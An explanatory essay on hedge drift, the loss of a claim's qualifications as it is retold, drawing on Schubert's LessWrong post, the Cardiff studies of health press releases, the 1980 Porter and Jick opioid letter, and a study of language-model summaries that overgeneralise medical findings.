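# Hedge drift: how qualified claims lose their hedges as they spread

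## Schubert's account of hedge drift

Hedge drift is the gradual loss of a claim's qualifications, or hedges, as people repeat it. The Swedish philosopher Stefan Schubert named it on May 1, 2016, in a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning.

Suppose a researcher writes that, if the participants kept accurate sleep diaries, an evening walk slightly shortens the time that poor sleepers over sixty take to fall asleep. A colleague cites the finding without mentioning the diaries. A columnist who has read the colleague's version leaves out the age and the poor sleep, and writes that an evening walk slightly shortens the time people take to fall asleep. A reader of the column drops "slightly" and tells a friend that an evening walk makes people fall asleep faster. Nobody has lied, and each version is close to the one before it, but the friend, who is thirty and sleeps well, has been given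 advice that the researcher never gave.

The colleague dropped an assumption, the columnist dropped a limit on whom the finding covers, and the reader dropped a degree word. Schubert listed all three kinds of hedge in a footnote that he edited the day after posting: terms such as "somewhat" and "slightly", modelling assumptions without which the conclusions do not follow, and qualifications about the domain in which a thesis holds. A hedge about domain, or "scope limit", states which people, conditions or period a finding covers. Words of doubt such as "may" are not on Schubert's list, but they belong there because they limit a claim just as much.

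Schubert thought the problem worst in messy fields like psychology and economics, where findings come with many hedges. He blamed the media most, though he added that other scientists often fail to pass the hedges on as well. He had three suggestions for authors:

1. Avoid pairing an eye-catching, hedge-free title or abstract with hedges that appear only in the body of the paper.
2. Make it very clear, preferably in the abstract, how far the conclusions depend on their assumptions, and choose wording that lowers the risk of misreading instead of wording that merely supplies an excuse afterwards.
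3. Warn readers against hedge drift in the abstract, using that term or a similar one.

Titles and abstracts without the necessary hedges are common. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) quotes a study of 194,631 social science articles with cross-sectional designs, which compare people at one point in time. Such designs can show that two things go together, but generally not that one causes the other. On average, 46% of the articles from 1980 to 2024 used causal language in the title or abstract, and the annual rate has risen from 20% to 60% since 2000. In an experiment the researchers ran with 1,105 people, participants often took abstracts with such wording to provide causal evidence. The authors who used causal language had themselves left the hedge "this is only an association" out of the most-read lines, before anyone else retold their findings.

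### From motte-and-bailey to the advanced version

Schubert explained hedge drift by comparing it with the motte-and-bailey doctrine, which Nicholas Shackel described in *The vacuity of postmodernist methodology* (2005). In medieval warfare, a motte was a stone tower on a mound, dark and dank but very hard to capture. The bailey was the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch. The owner lived in the bailey, retreated to the motte under heavy attack, and returned when the raiders gave up. Shackel argued that people defend some doctrines the same way, asserting an exciting claim, falling back on a dull but safe one when a critic presses them, and returning to the exciting claim once the critic has left.

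Shackel was criticizing postmodernist philosophers and sociologists. One of his examples fits Schubert's advice about titles rather well. Berger and Luckmann called their book *The Social Construction of Reality* (the bailey), but remarked early in the text that they meant the social construction of belief (the motte).

The idea reached a wider public through blogs, notably Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, from November 2014. One of its examples is sellers of quack medicine who tell patients that the treatment cures cancer. When faced with contrary evidence, they argue that people need hope and that even a placebo can comfort the sick, but they go back to promising cures once no one is challenging them.

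In an ordinary motte-and-bailey, one person or group moves back and forth between a bold claim and a hedged one. Schubert was interested in cases where different people hold the two positions. The author publishes the hedged claim and sticks to it, while other people, who may have no contact with the author, spread the version without hedges. In the title of his post Schubert called this "advanced motte-and-bailey", and he thought it both safer for the author and harder to detect. Someone who switches positions makes two incompatible statements, which a patient critic can compare. Switching also usually requires some vagueness, since the speaker has to pass off one claim as the other, and critics can object to the vagueness itself. When a claim drifts, the bold version can spread even though the author wrote precisely and every sentence they published survives scrutiny.

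### Three accusations

Schubert makes three accusations here, which are easy to run together.

One possible explanation for hedge drift is that some authors want it. Schubert wrote only that this would not surprise him. A commenter on his post went further, saying that most scientists are "intensely relaxed" about hedge drift (a phrase from the British politician Peter Mandelson) and may well choose their words to provoke it. The commenter called this the parsimonious explanation of why drift is so common. Neither gave an example of an author who had demonstrably planned it.

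A weaker accusation is that authors foresee the drift and do nothing about it. Schubert reasoned that because hedges are lost so often, authors must expect it to some extent, and that failing to act on that expectation is at least close to intellectual dishonesty.

Schubert also suspected authors of using hedges for plausible deniability. Such an author may not wish to mislead anyone, but includes the hedge to avoid blame if it happens and doesn't try to make sure readers notice it. Outsiders can partly check this suspicion by looking at where the hedge appears, because a hedge in the fourteenth paragraph protects its author about as well as one in the title but reaches far fewer readers. However, we would also expect poor placement from an author who simply didn't think about it.

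### When the bold and the modest claims belong to different people

The same difficulty comes up in arguments about groups. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation*, another post from the LessWrong circle, describes a discussion among a dozen people. Some argue for a bold claim and others for a modest one, while the rest hold something close to one or the other. An opponent who attacks the bold claim will meet replies that defend the modest claim, and will feel that the other side is dodging. Nobody is, because the dozen people formed their opinions more or less independently and happen to be in the same conversation. A footnote invites readers to design such a pair of claims on purpose, and to make sure that the believers in each gather in the same places, so the author plainly thought that it could be done deliberately too.

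*Against accusing people of motte and bailey* adds that the accusation is nearly impossible to disprove. Suppose group A always defends a sensible claim, group B always defends a crazy one, and group C asserts the crazy claim but retreats to the sensible one under pressure. A member of A who protests that "we" never believed the crazy claim can cite many honest examples, but the accuser can correctly cite C. Giving the groups separate names wouldn't settle the matter, since they might have divided the work between them. The post mentions the youth organisations of Finnish political parties, which often make more radical claims than the parent parties. This is probably partly deliberate and partly because younger people are more radical, and the parties benefit because nobody can tell how much is which.

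Shackel himself was less lenient toward groups. On the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he conceded that statements by different people cannot add up to a fallacy, because a fallacy is a defect in a single argument. But his term was for a doctrine, a body of propositions, and people who declare their adherence to a doctrine can fairly be criticized when some of them advance its bold part while others provide cover.

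This works for movements with declared members. It works less well for hedge drift, where the scientist and the headline writer share no doctrine. But the headline writer presents the bold claim as the scientist's own finding, which gives the scientist both a reason and the standing to correct it. Commenters on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* proposed a test along these lines. They suggested seeing whether the person with the reasonable view will say in public that the crazy view is wrong, and being suspicious if they refuse while benefiting from it. A scientist who writes to the newspaper to restore the missing hedge is probably not playing advanced motte-and-bailey. One who shares the article without comment might be, but might also not have had time to correct it.

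### Drift without a plan

Hedges can disappear steadily even when nobody has bad intentions. Michael Aird (2020), in *Memetic downside risks*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats ideas a little like organisms, since people copy them, alter them in copying, and repeat some versions more than others. He expects ideas to evolve towards simplicity, because simple versions are easier to remember and pass on; towards salience, because striking versions get noticed; and towards usefulness, real or apparent. A claim without its hedges is usually simpler and more striking, and it often seems more useful. For example, "This treatment cures cancer" sounds more useful than the same claim with a caveat about unrepresentative samples and uncontrolled variables. Aird notes that the tendency towards merely apparent usefulness should be weaker where people can easily check how useful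 an idea really is.

Schubert's main example is 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. It popularised "earning to give", which means seeking a high income in order to donate more. The charity says it always regarded this as one strategy among many, suitable for a minority of people. As the claim spread, it lost this limit on its scope. The public came to know the charity mainly as the organisation that tells people to get rich and give the money away, which hurt it by putting off some people who would otherwise have been interested. A comment under the post gives another example, Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Maslow's paper presented the idea as somewhat speculative and in need of testing, and allowed that people sometimes pursue higher needs before they have met all their lower ones, but the popular version omits these qualifications.

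Aird calls many of his claims speculative and asks for evidence on how often ideas evolve in each direction. Still, his account weakens the argument from parsimony. If shorter and bolder versions of a claim spread further whatever their authors intend, the frequency of hedge drift is no evidence that authors want it.

The following example is not Schubert's, and its numbers are made up. Suppose each retelling keeps a given hedge with probability 0.8, and nobody who has lost the hedge goes back to the source to recover it. The hedge then survives four retellings with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so it is more likely than not to be lost even though each person in the chain is fairly careful. If a claim has three such hedges, each lost independently, the probability that all three survive four retellings is only about 7%.

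That calculation includes forgetting but not selection. If people also repeat the hedge-free version twice as often as the hedged one, only about 14% of the copies in circulation in the fourth round of retellings still have the hedge, instead of 41%.

How much a lost hedge matters depends partly on how likely the assumption behind it is to hold. Suppose a claim is 70% likely to be true if an assumption holds and 10% likely if it doesn't. If the assumption has a 50% chance of holding, the claim's overall probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%. The author correctly writes "if the assumption holds, this is 70% likely". If someone then drops the "if", readers will think the claim is 70% likely when they should think it is 40% likely. If the assumption were 90% likely to hold, the overall probability would be 64%, and dropping the "if" would do little damage.

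### Must authors prevent it?

Schubert derives the duty to act from a principle he calls consequentialist, meaning that it is based on results. The principle is that if you have strong reasons to believe something bad will happen, and you could prevent it by fairly simple means, you are obliged to do so. Applying it to hedge drift requires showing that authors can foresee the loss of their hedges, that the loss does harm, and that they can easily prevent it.

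Foresight seems the easiest of these to grant, at least for authors whose work attracts attention. Harm varies a great deal, as the difference between an assumption with a 50% chance of being true and one with a 90% chance suggests, so the duty should be strongest where the claim depends on a doubtful assumption.

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that authors can easily prevent hedge drift. One commenter objected that people can only be obliged to achieve what is possible, and that hedge loss might be inevitable. The toy model partly supports this objection. If an author guarantees that the first reteller keeps the hedge, its chance of surviving four retellings rises from 41% to 51%, because the author doesn't control the other three. Wording that raises the chance of keeping the hedge at each retelling from 0.8 to 0.9 has a larger effect, increasing survival to about 66%.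 So authors probably can't prevent drift, but they can reduce it, and the objection doesn't rule out a duty to reduce a harm when doing so takes little effort. Schubert's three suggestions depend only on this weaker duty.

Another commenter objected that Schubert was asking each scientist to accept wordier, duller titles and less attention for everyone else's benefit, and that such requests have a poor record. The commenter also feared that they might backfire. If conscientious scientists all hedged their titles, journalists would pass them over for careless colleagues with exciting ones, and the science in the news would get worse. Schubert agreed that this was a potential problem, as it is for many norms when outsiders cannot easily observe who complies. He added that his suggestions were for people who already want to reduce hedge drift, and that getting scientists to want this is probably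 harder.

Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* cites research, beginning with a study of cancer news, in which audiences found scientists and journalists more trustworthy when the coverage included caveats and attributed them to the scientists who did the work. This suggests that hedging hurts authors less with readers than they fear, though the research doesn't show whether an editor would have picked the hedged paper. Another participant in the thread wanted journals to enforce rules on titles, which would apply to careful and careless authors alike, and noted that a title can name the relationship under study without stating a result. The philosopher Ben Levinstein suggested to Schubert that preventing drift is partly the job of editors. Schubert saw some merit in this, but observed that editors often have incentives to encourage drift.

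*authors have a responsibility to communicate clearly* is stricter about a related excuse, that an author was right but wrote sloppily. It argues that the excuse is harmful because an unclear claim has the same bad effects as a wrong one, words lose their meaning, authors escape their core responsibility, and dishonest people get a social shield. This criticism applies fully to an author who leaves the hedge out of the title, but it is less fair to one whose hedge someone else removed from the title.

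All of this assumes that authors believe their own hedges. Some may not, and one commenter thought Schubert's remedy was wrong for them. In the commenter's view, an author who really wants to make the bold claim should do so openly from the start and, if anything, explain why the hedges aren't needed.

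## Health research on its way into the news

Schubert blamed the media most for hedge drift. A commenter on his post, speaking from experience as an academic, thought it started earlier. The commenter wrote that most departments "simply pre-hedge-drift their press releases" and that science journalists often have nothing else to work with. Universities and journals send press releases to journalists to announce studies. Because the paper, the press release and the news story are all in writing, researchers can compare them to see at which step the wording changed.

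For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues at Cardiff University collected 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They judged the releases and stories against the papers, whether or not the papers were right. They looked for advice that was more direct than the paper's, causal claims from correlational studies that were stronger than the paper's, and conclusions about humans that went beyond those the paper drew from research on animals, cells or simulations.

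For causal claims they used a scale with seven levels:

1. no statement about a relation
2. a statement that there is no relation
3. correlation (wine "is associated with" cancer)
4. ambiguous wording (wine is "linked to" cancer)
5. conditional cause (wine "might increase" cancer risk)
6. possible cause (wine "can increase" cancer risk)
7. unconditional cause (wine "increases" cancer risk)

Coders rated the headline and first two sentences of each press release and news story. For the paper, they rated the strongest statement in the abstract or discussion. A release that changes "is associated with" to "might increase" counts as an overstatement, even though "might" is a hedge.

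Of the press releases about correlational studies, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper. When the release overstated the claim, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The odds of an overstated story were therefore about 20 times as high when the release overstated (the odds ratio, 81/19 divided by 18/82). For advice, 40% of releases went beyond the paper, and 58% of news stories did when the release did, compared with 17% when it did not. For conclusions about humans, 36% of releases went beyond the paper, and 86% of news stories did when the release did, compared with 10% when it did not.

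Most releases were faithful to the paper, so estimating how much of the overstatement in the news began in the release takes the number of stories of each kind as well as these percentages. Of the 92 stories about studies whose release overstated a causal claim, 81%, or about 75, overstated it too. Of the 169 stories about the other studies, whose releases were faithful, 18%, or about 30, overstated the claim. So about 75 of 105 overstated stories, or roughly 70%, followed a release that already had the problem. The same calculation gives about 76% for advice and 86% for conclusions about humans.

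About a fifth of the stories that followed an overstated release did not overstate the claim. Some of the journalists may have read the paper and restored the hedge, while others may just have happened to choose weaker words. Either way, a lost hedge can return, contrary to the simple model of repeated retelling.

### Who drops the hedge, and why

Sumner and colleagues conclude that most of the responsibility for exaggerated press releases lies with scientists rather than with press officers, because scientists usually help to draft university press releases and approve them before they go out. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own press releases were exaggerated. This supports Schubert's weaker accusation, that authors foresee the loss of their hedges and let it happen, but it doesn't show that they wanted it. Press officers told other researchers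 in interviews that they felt a strong obligation to avoid hype, and anyone trying to write shorter, more direct sentences can drop a "may" by accident.

There is better evidence of intent for animal research. Researchers and press officers told the Cardiff group that one motive for describing animal findings in human terms was to avoid identifying animal research facilities. So some people deliberately left out that a finding came from animals, but they did it to protect a laboratory rather than to make the finding sound bolder.

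The Cardiff study is correlational, so it can't rule out that press officers and journalists overstate the same papers independently. Some papers may be easier to overstate, for example because they discuss a causal mechanism at length. Other evidence that journalists work from press releases makes independent overstatement less likely as the main explanation.

The 33% also depends on how finely the scale divides causal wording. The Cardiff group later found that readers do not consistently treat "might increase" as stronger than "linked to" or "associated with", but they do treat "can increase" and "increases" as stronger. When the researchers reanalysed the 2011 releases and counted only those two levels as overstatement, the share fell to 19% (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*). The strong association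 between releases and news remained.

### Replications

The Cardiff group repeated the study twice. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined releases issued in 2014 and 2015 by the 20 universities in the original study. An independent Dutch study, *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"; Schat, Bossema and colleagues, 2018), examined 129 releases and 185 news articles. The results for causal claims are very similar, although the Dutch figures also include other overstated conclusions.

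| Study | Source of the releases | Overstated releases | Overstated stories after an overstated release | Overstated stories after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues | UK universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Sumner and colleagues | Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Bratton and colleagues | UK universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Schat and colleagues | Dutch universities, 2015 | 20% | 92% | 6% |

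Journals' press releases overstated claims less often than universities' did, although scientists are usually less involved in writing journals' releases. This is hard to reconcile with the common belief among scientists that they restrain their press offices. The Cardiff group suggests that journals feel less need to compete for attention.

The result for advice did not replicate. In the 2014–15 sample, 49% of stories overstated the advice when the release did and 60% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues think their definition of overstated advice was at fault. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, and the press officer adds the hedge that people still shouldn't eat too much of it, the coders have to record the hedge as overstated advice because it isn't in the paper.

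The association for animal research did hold up, but the share of overstated releases fell from 36% to 21%. In between, most of the universities had signed a national agreement to mention animal research openly in their press releases. The researchers think the agreement probably caused the fall. If so, institutions can restore a scope limit fairly quickly once they no longer have a reason to hide it.

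### Does caution cost coverage?

One commenter feared that if careful scientists hedged their claims, journalists would cover careless scientists instead. Another replied that journalists already favour bold claims so heavily that things could hardly get worse.

The observational studies mostly did not find the preference that both commenters assumed. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of releases with overstated causal claims got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the combined university and journal data, 63% of releases with a caveat about causation got coverage, compared with 47% of those without one, but press officers may have felt free to add caveats mainly when they expected plenty of interest anyway. The Dutch team, however, found that overstated releases were 1.45 times as likely to get coverage. The 95% confidence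 interval ran from 1.02 to 2.04, so the true advantage could be anything from almost nothing to a doubling.

An experiment can vary the wording of a press release without varying the newsworthiness of the study. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran one with nine UK press offices, which sent them 312 releases shortly before publication. They randomly assigned each release to one of two changes, to both, or to neither. One change aligned the headline and main claims with the evidence, using wording such as "may" or "linked to" for correlational studies and direct causal claims for experiments. The other added a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. For the control group, which received neither change, they suggested only an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could accept, edit or reject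 any suggestion. Two researchers who did not know how each release had been assigned then coded 2,257 news items.

The groups hardly differed when compared by random assignment. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news items when the researchers had tried to align the press release with it and in 52% when they had not. Main claims matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of items, respectively. Statements about causation appeared in 15% of items when the researchers had suggested including one and in 10% when they had not. Only the headline difference was statistically significant.

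The news hardly differed between the groups because the press releases hardly differed. Many press offices were already writing cautiously before they received any suggestions, perhaps because offices that join such a trial are already changing their habits. They accepted only 41% of the suggestions for headlines and 60% of those for main claims. Among the final releases on observational studies, 91% had cautious main claims in the groups with this intervention, compared with 82% in the groups without it.

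Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the news by the wording of the published releases. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of items when the release's headline did and in 32% when it did not. For main claims the figures were 67% and 39%. This comparison reflects what journalists saw, but it loses the benefit of randomisation because press officers decided which wording went out. Those who chose cautious wording may have been announcing different kinds of studies or dealing with different reporters. The result therefore can't prove that cautious releases cause cautious news, although that is the obvious explanation, since journalists read the releases.

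Explicit statements about causation carried over from press releases into the news much less often than cautious wording did. They appeared in 20% of news items when the release had one, and in under 1% when it did not. In the earlier Cardiff data, 46% of stories included a caveat about causation when the release did. The gap may exist because the trial counted a narrower kind of statement, or because caveats worked better when they were rare, as the Cardiff group had warned they might.

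Cautious wording within the main claim, such as "may", seems to survive more often than a caveat in a separate sentence further down. For observational studies, 64% of news items had a cautious main claim when the release did, compared with 34% when it did not, so some of the 64% would have been cautious anyway. The difference still supports Schubert's advice to choose wording that prevents misreading over wording that only provides an excuse.

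The trial found no loss of coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to align their claims. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because releases with almost the same wording should get almost the same coverage whatever journalists prefer. Comparing releases by their actual content is more informative, though again not randomised. Coverage was 58% for releases with aligned claims and 60% for those without, which was not a significant difference. Releases with a statement about causation did better than those without one (66% against 52%).

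Bratton and colleagues describe a small experiment that tests the commenter's prediction more directly. Trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and whether there was a caveat. Neither difference seemed to affect their choices, and they most often cited the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience as their reasons.

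So the strong version of the objection, that journalists ignore cautious science, is wrong, at least for press releases in Britain. A weaker version could still be true, because bold claims might stand out more than they do now if nearly all careful scientists hedged, as the commenter imagined. No study has created those conditions.

Press releases may have improved since. Bratton and colleagues compared the first six months of 2014 with the same months of 2015, just after the original Cardiff paper appeared. Among releases on correlational studies whose papers made no causal claim, the share that made one fell from 28% to 13%. Bratton and colleagues do not claim that the Cardiff paper caused the fall. By a similar measure, the rate in 2011 was 19%, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high.

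Overstatement in the news fell less, from 30% to 20%, which could be chance. We should expect a small fall even if releases do influence the news. Suppose 70% of stories overstate when the release does and 15% when it does not. If 28% of releases overstated, about 30% of stories would too (0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72%). If 13% of releases did, about 22% of stories would (0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87%). Halving overstatement in releases would therefore remove only about a quarter of it from the news, because journalists still add some causal claims of their own.

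### Evidence that news is more cautious than the paper

Jeanne Fahnestock, who writes on the rhetoric of science, and others have argued that popular accounts remove hedges and make findings sound more certain. Pei and Jurgens (2021) tested this in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, using a much larger and broader set of findings than the Cardiff group's, and found the opposite.

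Researchers asked trained annotators to rate how certain each scientific finding sounded on a six-point scale, and used about 1,500 of these findings to train and test a language model that predicts the ratings. They then applied the model to 6,586 findings that appeared both in a paper's abstract and in a US news story. After adjusting for field, journal, sentence length, readability and other factors, the news version sounded less certain on average than the abstract.

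Part of the difference arises because journalists were more likely to express uncertainty about quantities, perhaps because they write "roughly" instead of giving the exact figure. A story that changes 247 patients to "roughly 250" is less certain by this measure, but its main claim is just as certain as before. Pei and Jurgens also found that journalists more often drop scientists' doubts about their own interpretation, such as "we suspect", which is the kind of loss Fahnestock had in mind.

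Certainty and causal strength can change in opposite directions when a finding is retold. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A paper reported, with high certainty, that fathers' conversations about weight correlated with dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. The retelling was that talking to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. The word "could" makes this less certain than the original, so it would count as more cautious on Pei and Jurgens's certainty measure. On the seven-level Cardiff scale it is an overstatement, because a possible cause ranks above a correlation. The retelling also replaced fathers with parents in general, and neither measure captures that broader scope.

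The two studies also used different measures. The Cardiff group reported the share of stories that went beyond the paper, and looked only at correlational studies when it measured causal claims. Pei and Jurgens averaged increases and decreases over all kinds of research. If a third of stories overstate and a larger number understate, both results are correct. Pei and Jurgens may also have missed the boldest retellings, because they picked out news sentences with words such as "find" or "conclude" and matched them to the abstract by shared vocabulary. The Cardiff coders read the headline and opening sentences, however freely the journalist had written them.

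Wührl and colleagues found changes in both directions when people compared 800 findings with their retellings in news and tweets. About 15% of the findings that were certain in the paper became uncertain, and 13% of the uncertain ones became certain. In the news, 14% of findings became more causal. Scope changed more often, with 42.5% of findings becoming more general and 28.5% more specific. In tweets, the figures were 67% and 17%. Agreement between annotators was low, so some of the apparent changes must be noise. But noise alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the shift towards generality is probably real.

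The comparison also depends on which part of the paper is used. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, compared news with whole papers, using 1.1 million matched pairs of sentences. They again found that journalists play down the certainty and strength of findings in abstracts, though this confirmation is not fully independent, because Pei and Jurgens are co-authors and the study reused their approach to measuring certainty. But the news overstated findings that appear in the limitations section. Abstracts may already leave out caveats that appear in the limitations, so a journalist could soften the abstract a little and still be bolder than the paper as a whole. Scientists may also write more tentatively in a limitations section, so that almost any retelling looks bold by comparison.

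The Cardiff coders compared each story with the strongest claim in the paper's abstract or discussion, so hedges missing from abstracts cannot explain their results. However, the Cardiff figures leave out any overstatement already in the published paper. Bratton and colleagues estimated that about 40% of 168 correlational papers already made causal claims. If the press releases for the other 60% overstated at the 2014 rate of 28%, they added causal claims to about 17% of all the studies. Causal claims about correlational research therefore seem to start in the paper more often than in the press release, though some of the papers' claims may have been justified, since large and well-replicated observational studies can support causal conclusions.

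## A 1980 letter on opioid addiction, and summaries written by AI

Experts also lose hedges when they write for one another. On January 10, 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. Over the following decades, hundreds of medical articles cited it, often as evidence about patients whom Porter and Jick had not studied.

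Porter and Jick searched their files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients given a narcotic. They concluded that addiction was rare in patients with no such history, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals.

Later accounts often get these facts wrong. CBS News reported that nearly 40,000 patients had been given the drugs, but about 70% of them had not. A *Los Angeles Times* story excerpted in California Healthline's *How One Letter To The Editor Helped Shape The Course* gives the number of patients as 11,822 instead of 11,882. Inverse said the letter was about chronic pain, which the letter doesn't mention. A medical review, *The opioid epidemic*, places the four addictions "after leaving the hospital". That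 error matters most because it implies that someone monitored the patients after discharge.

Nobody did, as far as the letter shows. It also doesn't give doses, the length of treatment, or how anyone recognised addiction. A patient who received a single dose counts the same as one treated for weeks. Readers can therefore infer very little from the figures about the risk of addiction for someone who takes oxycodone at home for months.

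The title omits both limits on the letter's finding, that the patients were in hospital and that they had no history of addiction. Schubert warned against unhedged titles like this one. But the letter is only about a hundred words long, so anyone who read past the title would have seen both limits within seconds.

### The 608 citations

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), by Leung and colleagues in Canada, examined the 608 articles that had cited the letter by the end of March 2017. Of these, 439 (72.2%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) didn't mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. These counts imply that at least 322 articles, more than half, did both.

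Some authors left out the hospital setting and also overstated the finding. Porter and Jick wrote that "the development of addiction is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction". One sentence citing their letter, reproduced in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, reads: "This pain population with no abuse history is literally at no risk for addiction." Its author kept the limit on patients' history but changed "rare" to "no risk" and hospital patients to people with pain.

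The count doesn't show why the authors left out the hospital. Some may have read only the title, and others may have copied the citation from an earlier article. The 491 articles didn't necessarily all misuse the letter, since an author can criticise it without mentioning the hospital. BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis* merged the two findings, reporting that about 80% of the citations used the letter to justify opioids, when the correct figure is 72%.

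Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone. Purdue had an obvious motive to ignore the letter's scope limit. According to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, Purdue claimed in the 1990s that being in pain protects patients from misusing opioids. Purdue relied on the letter and on a study that found no addiction among 10,000 burn patients.

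Schubert suspected that authors may welcome hedge drift, but in this case the company that repeated the claim had the most to gain from it. Jick told NPR that the letter had caused him "a lot of angst", and that none of his group's nearly 400 papers on drug safety had got into "such a bizarre and unhealthy situation" (NPR Illinois, 2017). We can't tell from his regret what he foresaw in 1980, but there is no sign that he wanted the bold version to spread. In 2017 the journal attached a warning to the letter. In a *BMJ* editorial, Becker called this step unprecedented.

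Leung and colleagues also wrote that they believed the citations had contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. This is plausible, but they counted articles and didn't measure prescriptions or doctors' reasons for writing them. The rise in citations after OxyContin's launch doesn't show that the citations affected prescribing, because Purdue's marketing could have increased both prescribing and the number of articles about opioids.

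Doctors also had other sources of reassurance, such as "pseudoaddiction", the idea that patients who seem addicted may really be undertreated for pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the idea by 2014 and none that had tested it empirically. Doctors might have prescribed nearly as many opioids without the letter. But when others repeat the researchers' claim about the letter, the "we believe" tends to disappear. CBS News, for example, reported as a fact that the letter "helped seed a nationwide epidemic".

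### When a hedge should go

Losing hedges is also a normal part of successful science. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described the process in *Laboratory Life* (1979), which draws on the two years Latour spent observing a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. They sorted scientists' statements into five types:

1. speculation, typically at the end of a paper or in conversation
2. tentative claims, worded to draw attention to the evidence that is still missing
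3. claims attributed to someone, such as "Smith reported that A causes B"
4. plain statements, such as "A causes B", of the kind found in textbooks
5. facts so familiar that nobody bothers to state them

A statement moves down this list as scientists drop the qualifying phrases, which Latour and Woolgar called modalities. For example, researchers argued for years over the chemical structure of TRF, a hormone the laboratory studied. After 1969 they stated the structure without qualification and used the hormone.

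Articles that turned "Porter and Jick found few cases in hospital" into "addiction is rare" made the same kind of change. Latour and Woolgar described how scientists come to treat statements as facts, and deliberately didn't explain this by the statements being true, so their scheme can't distinguish justified changes from unjustified ones. To tell them apart, we have to check whether anyone has since obtained evidence on the point the hedge concerned, as the chemists had for TRF.

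Applying the letter's finding outside hospitals would have required evidence from patients taking opioids at home for a long time. The burn study couldn't provide it, because serious burns are also treated in hospital. A 1986 study by Portenoy and Foley followed people on extended treatment, but only 38 of them. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* reports no abuse among them, while *The opioid epidemic* reports misuse in two. Even if there were none, the true rate could have been up to about 8%, more than 200 times the rate in the letter (at 8%, a sample of 38 would contain no cases about 4% of the time). An author in the 1990s could fairly have called the long-term evidence encouraging but thin, though nobody had grounds to drop the letter's limit to hospital patients.

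### Summaries written by AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarise research for doctors, students and journalists. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether the summaries keep the original texts' limits on how far their findings apply. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2) were chosen in January 2024, and six newer models were tested in March 2025.

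Human coders classed a conclusion as general if it described a whole category of people or things without a word such as "many", used the present tense, or recommended an action. In one paper, the diabetes drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" in controlling the blood sugar of young people with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks, at two specified doses. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The change to the present tense extends the result from the people in the trial to everyone like them. LLaMA's version also leaves out the doses, the period and the comparison with placebo.

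Other changes were smaller. One abstract said that coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and a summary of it said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would find this change harmless, and the summary's general claim may well be true, but Peters and Chin-Yee measured only whether a summary went beyond its source.

The table shows the percentage of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a general conclusion. Only 20% of the abstracts contained one. The last column gives the results when the researchers told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

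| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may encourage it, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. They tested only one wording of the request.

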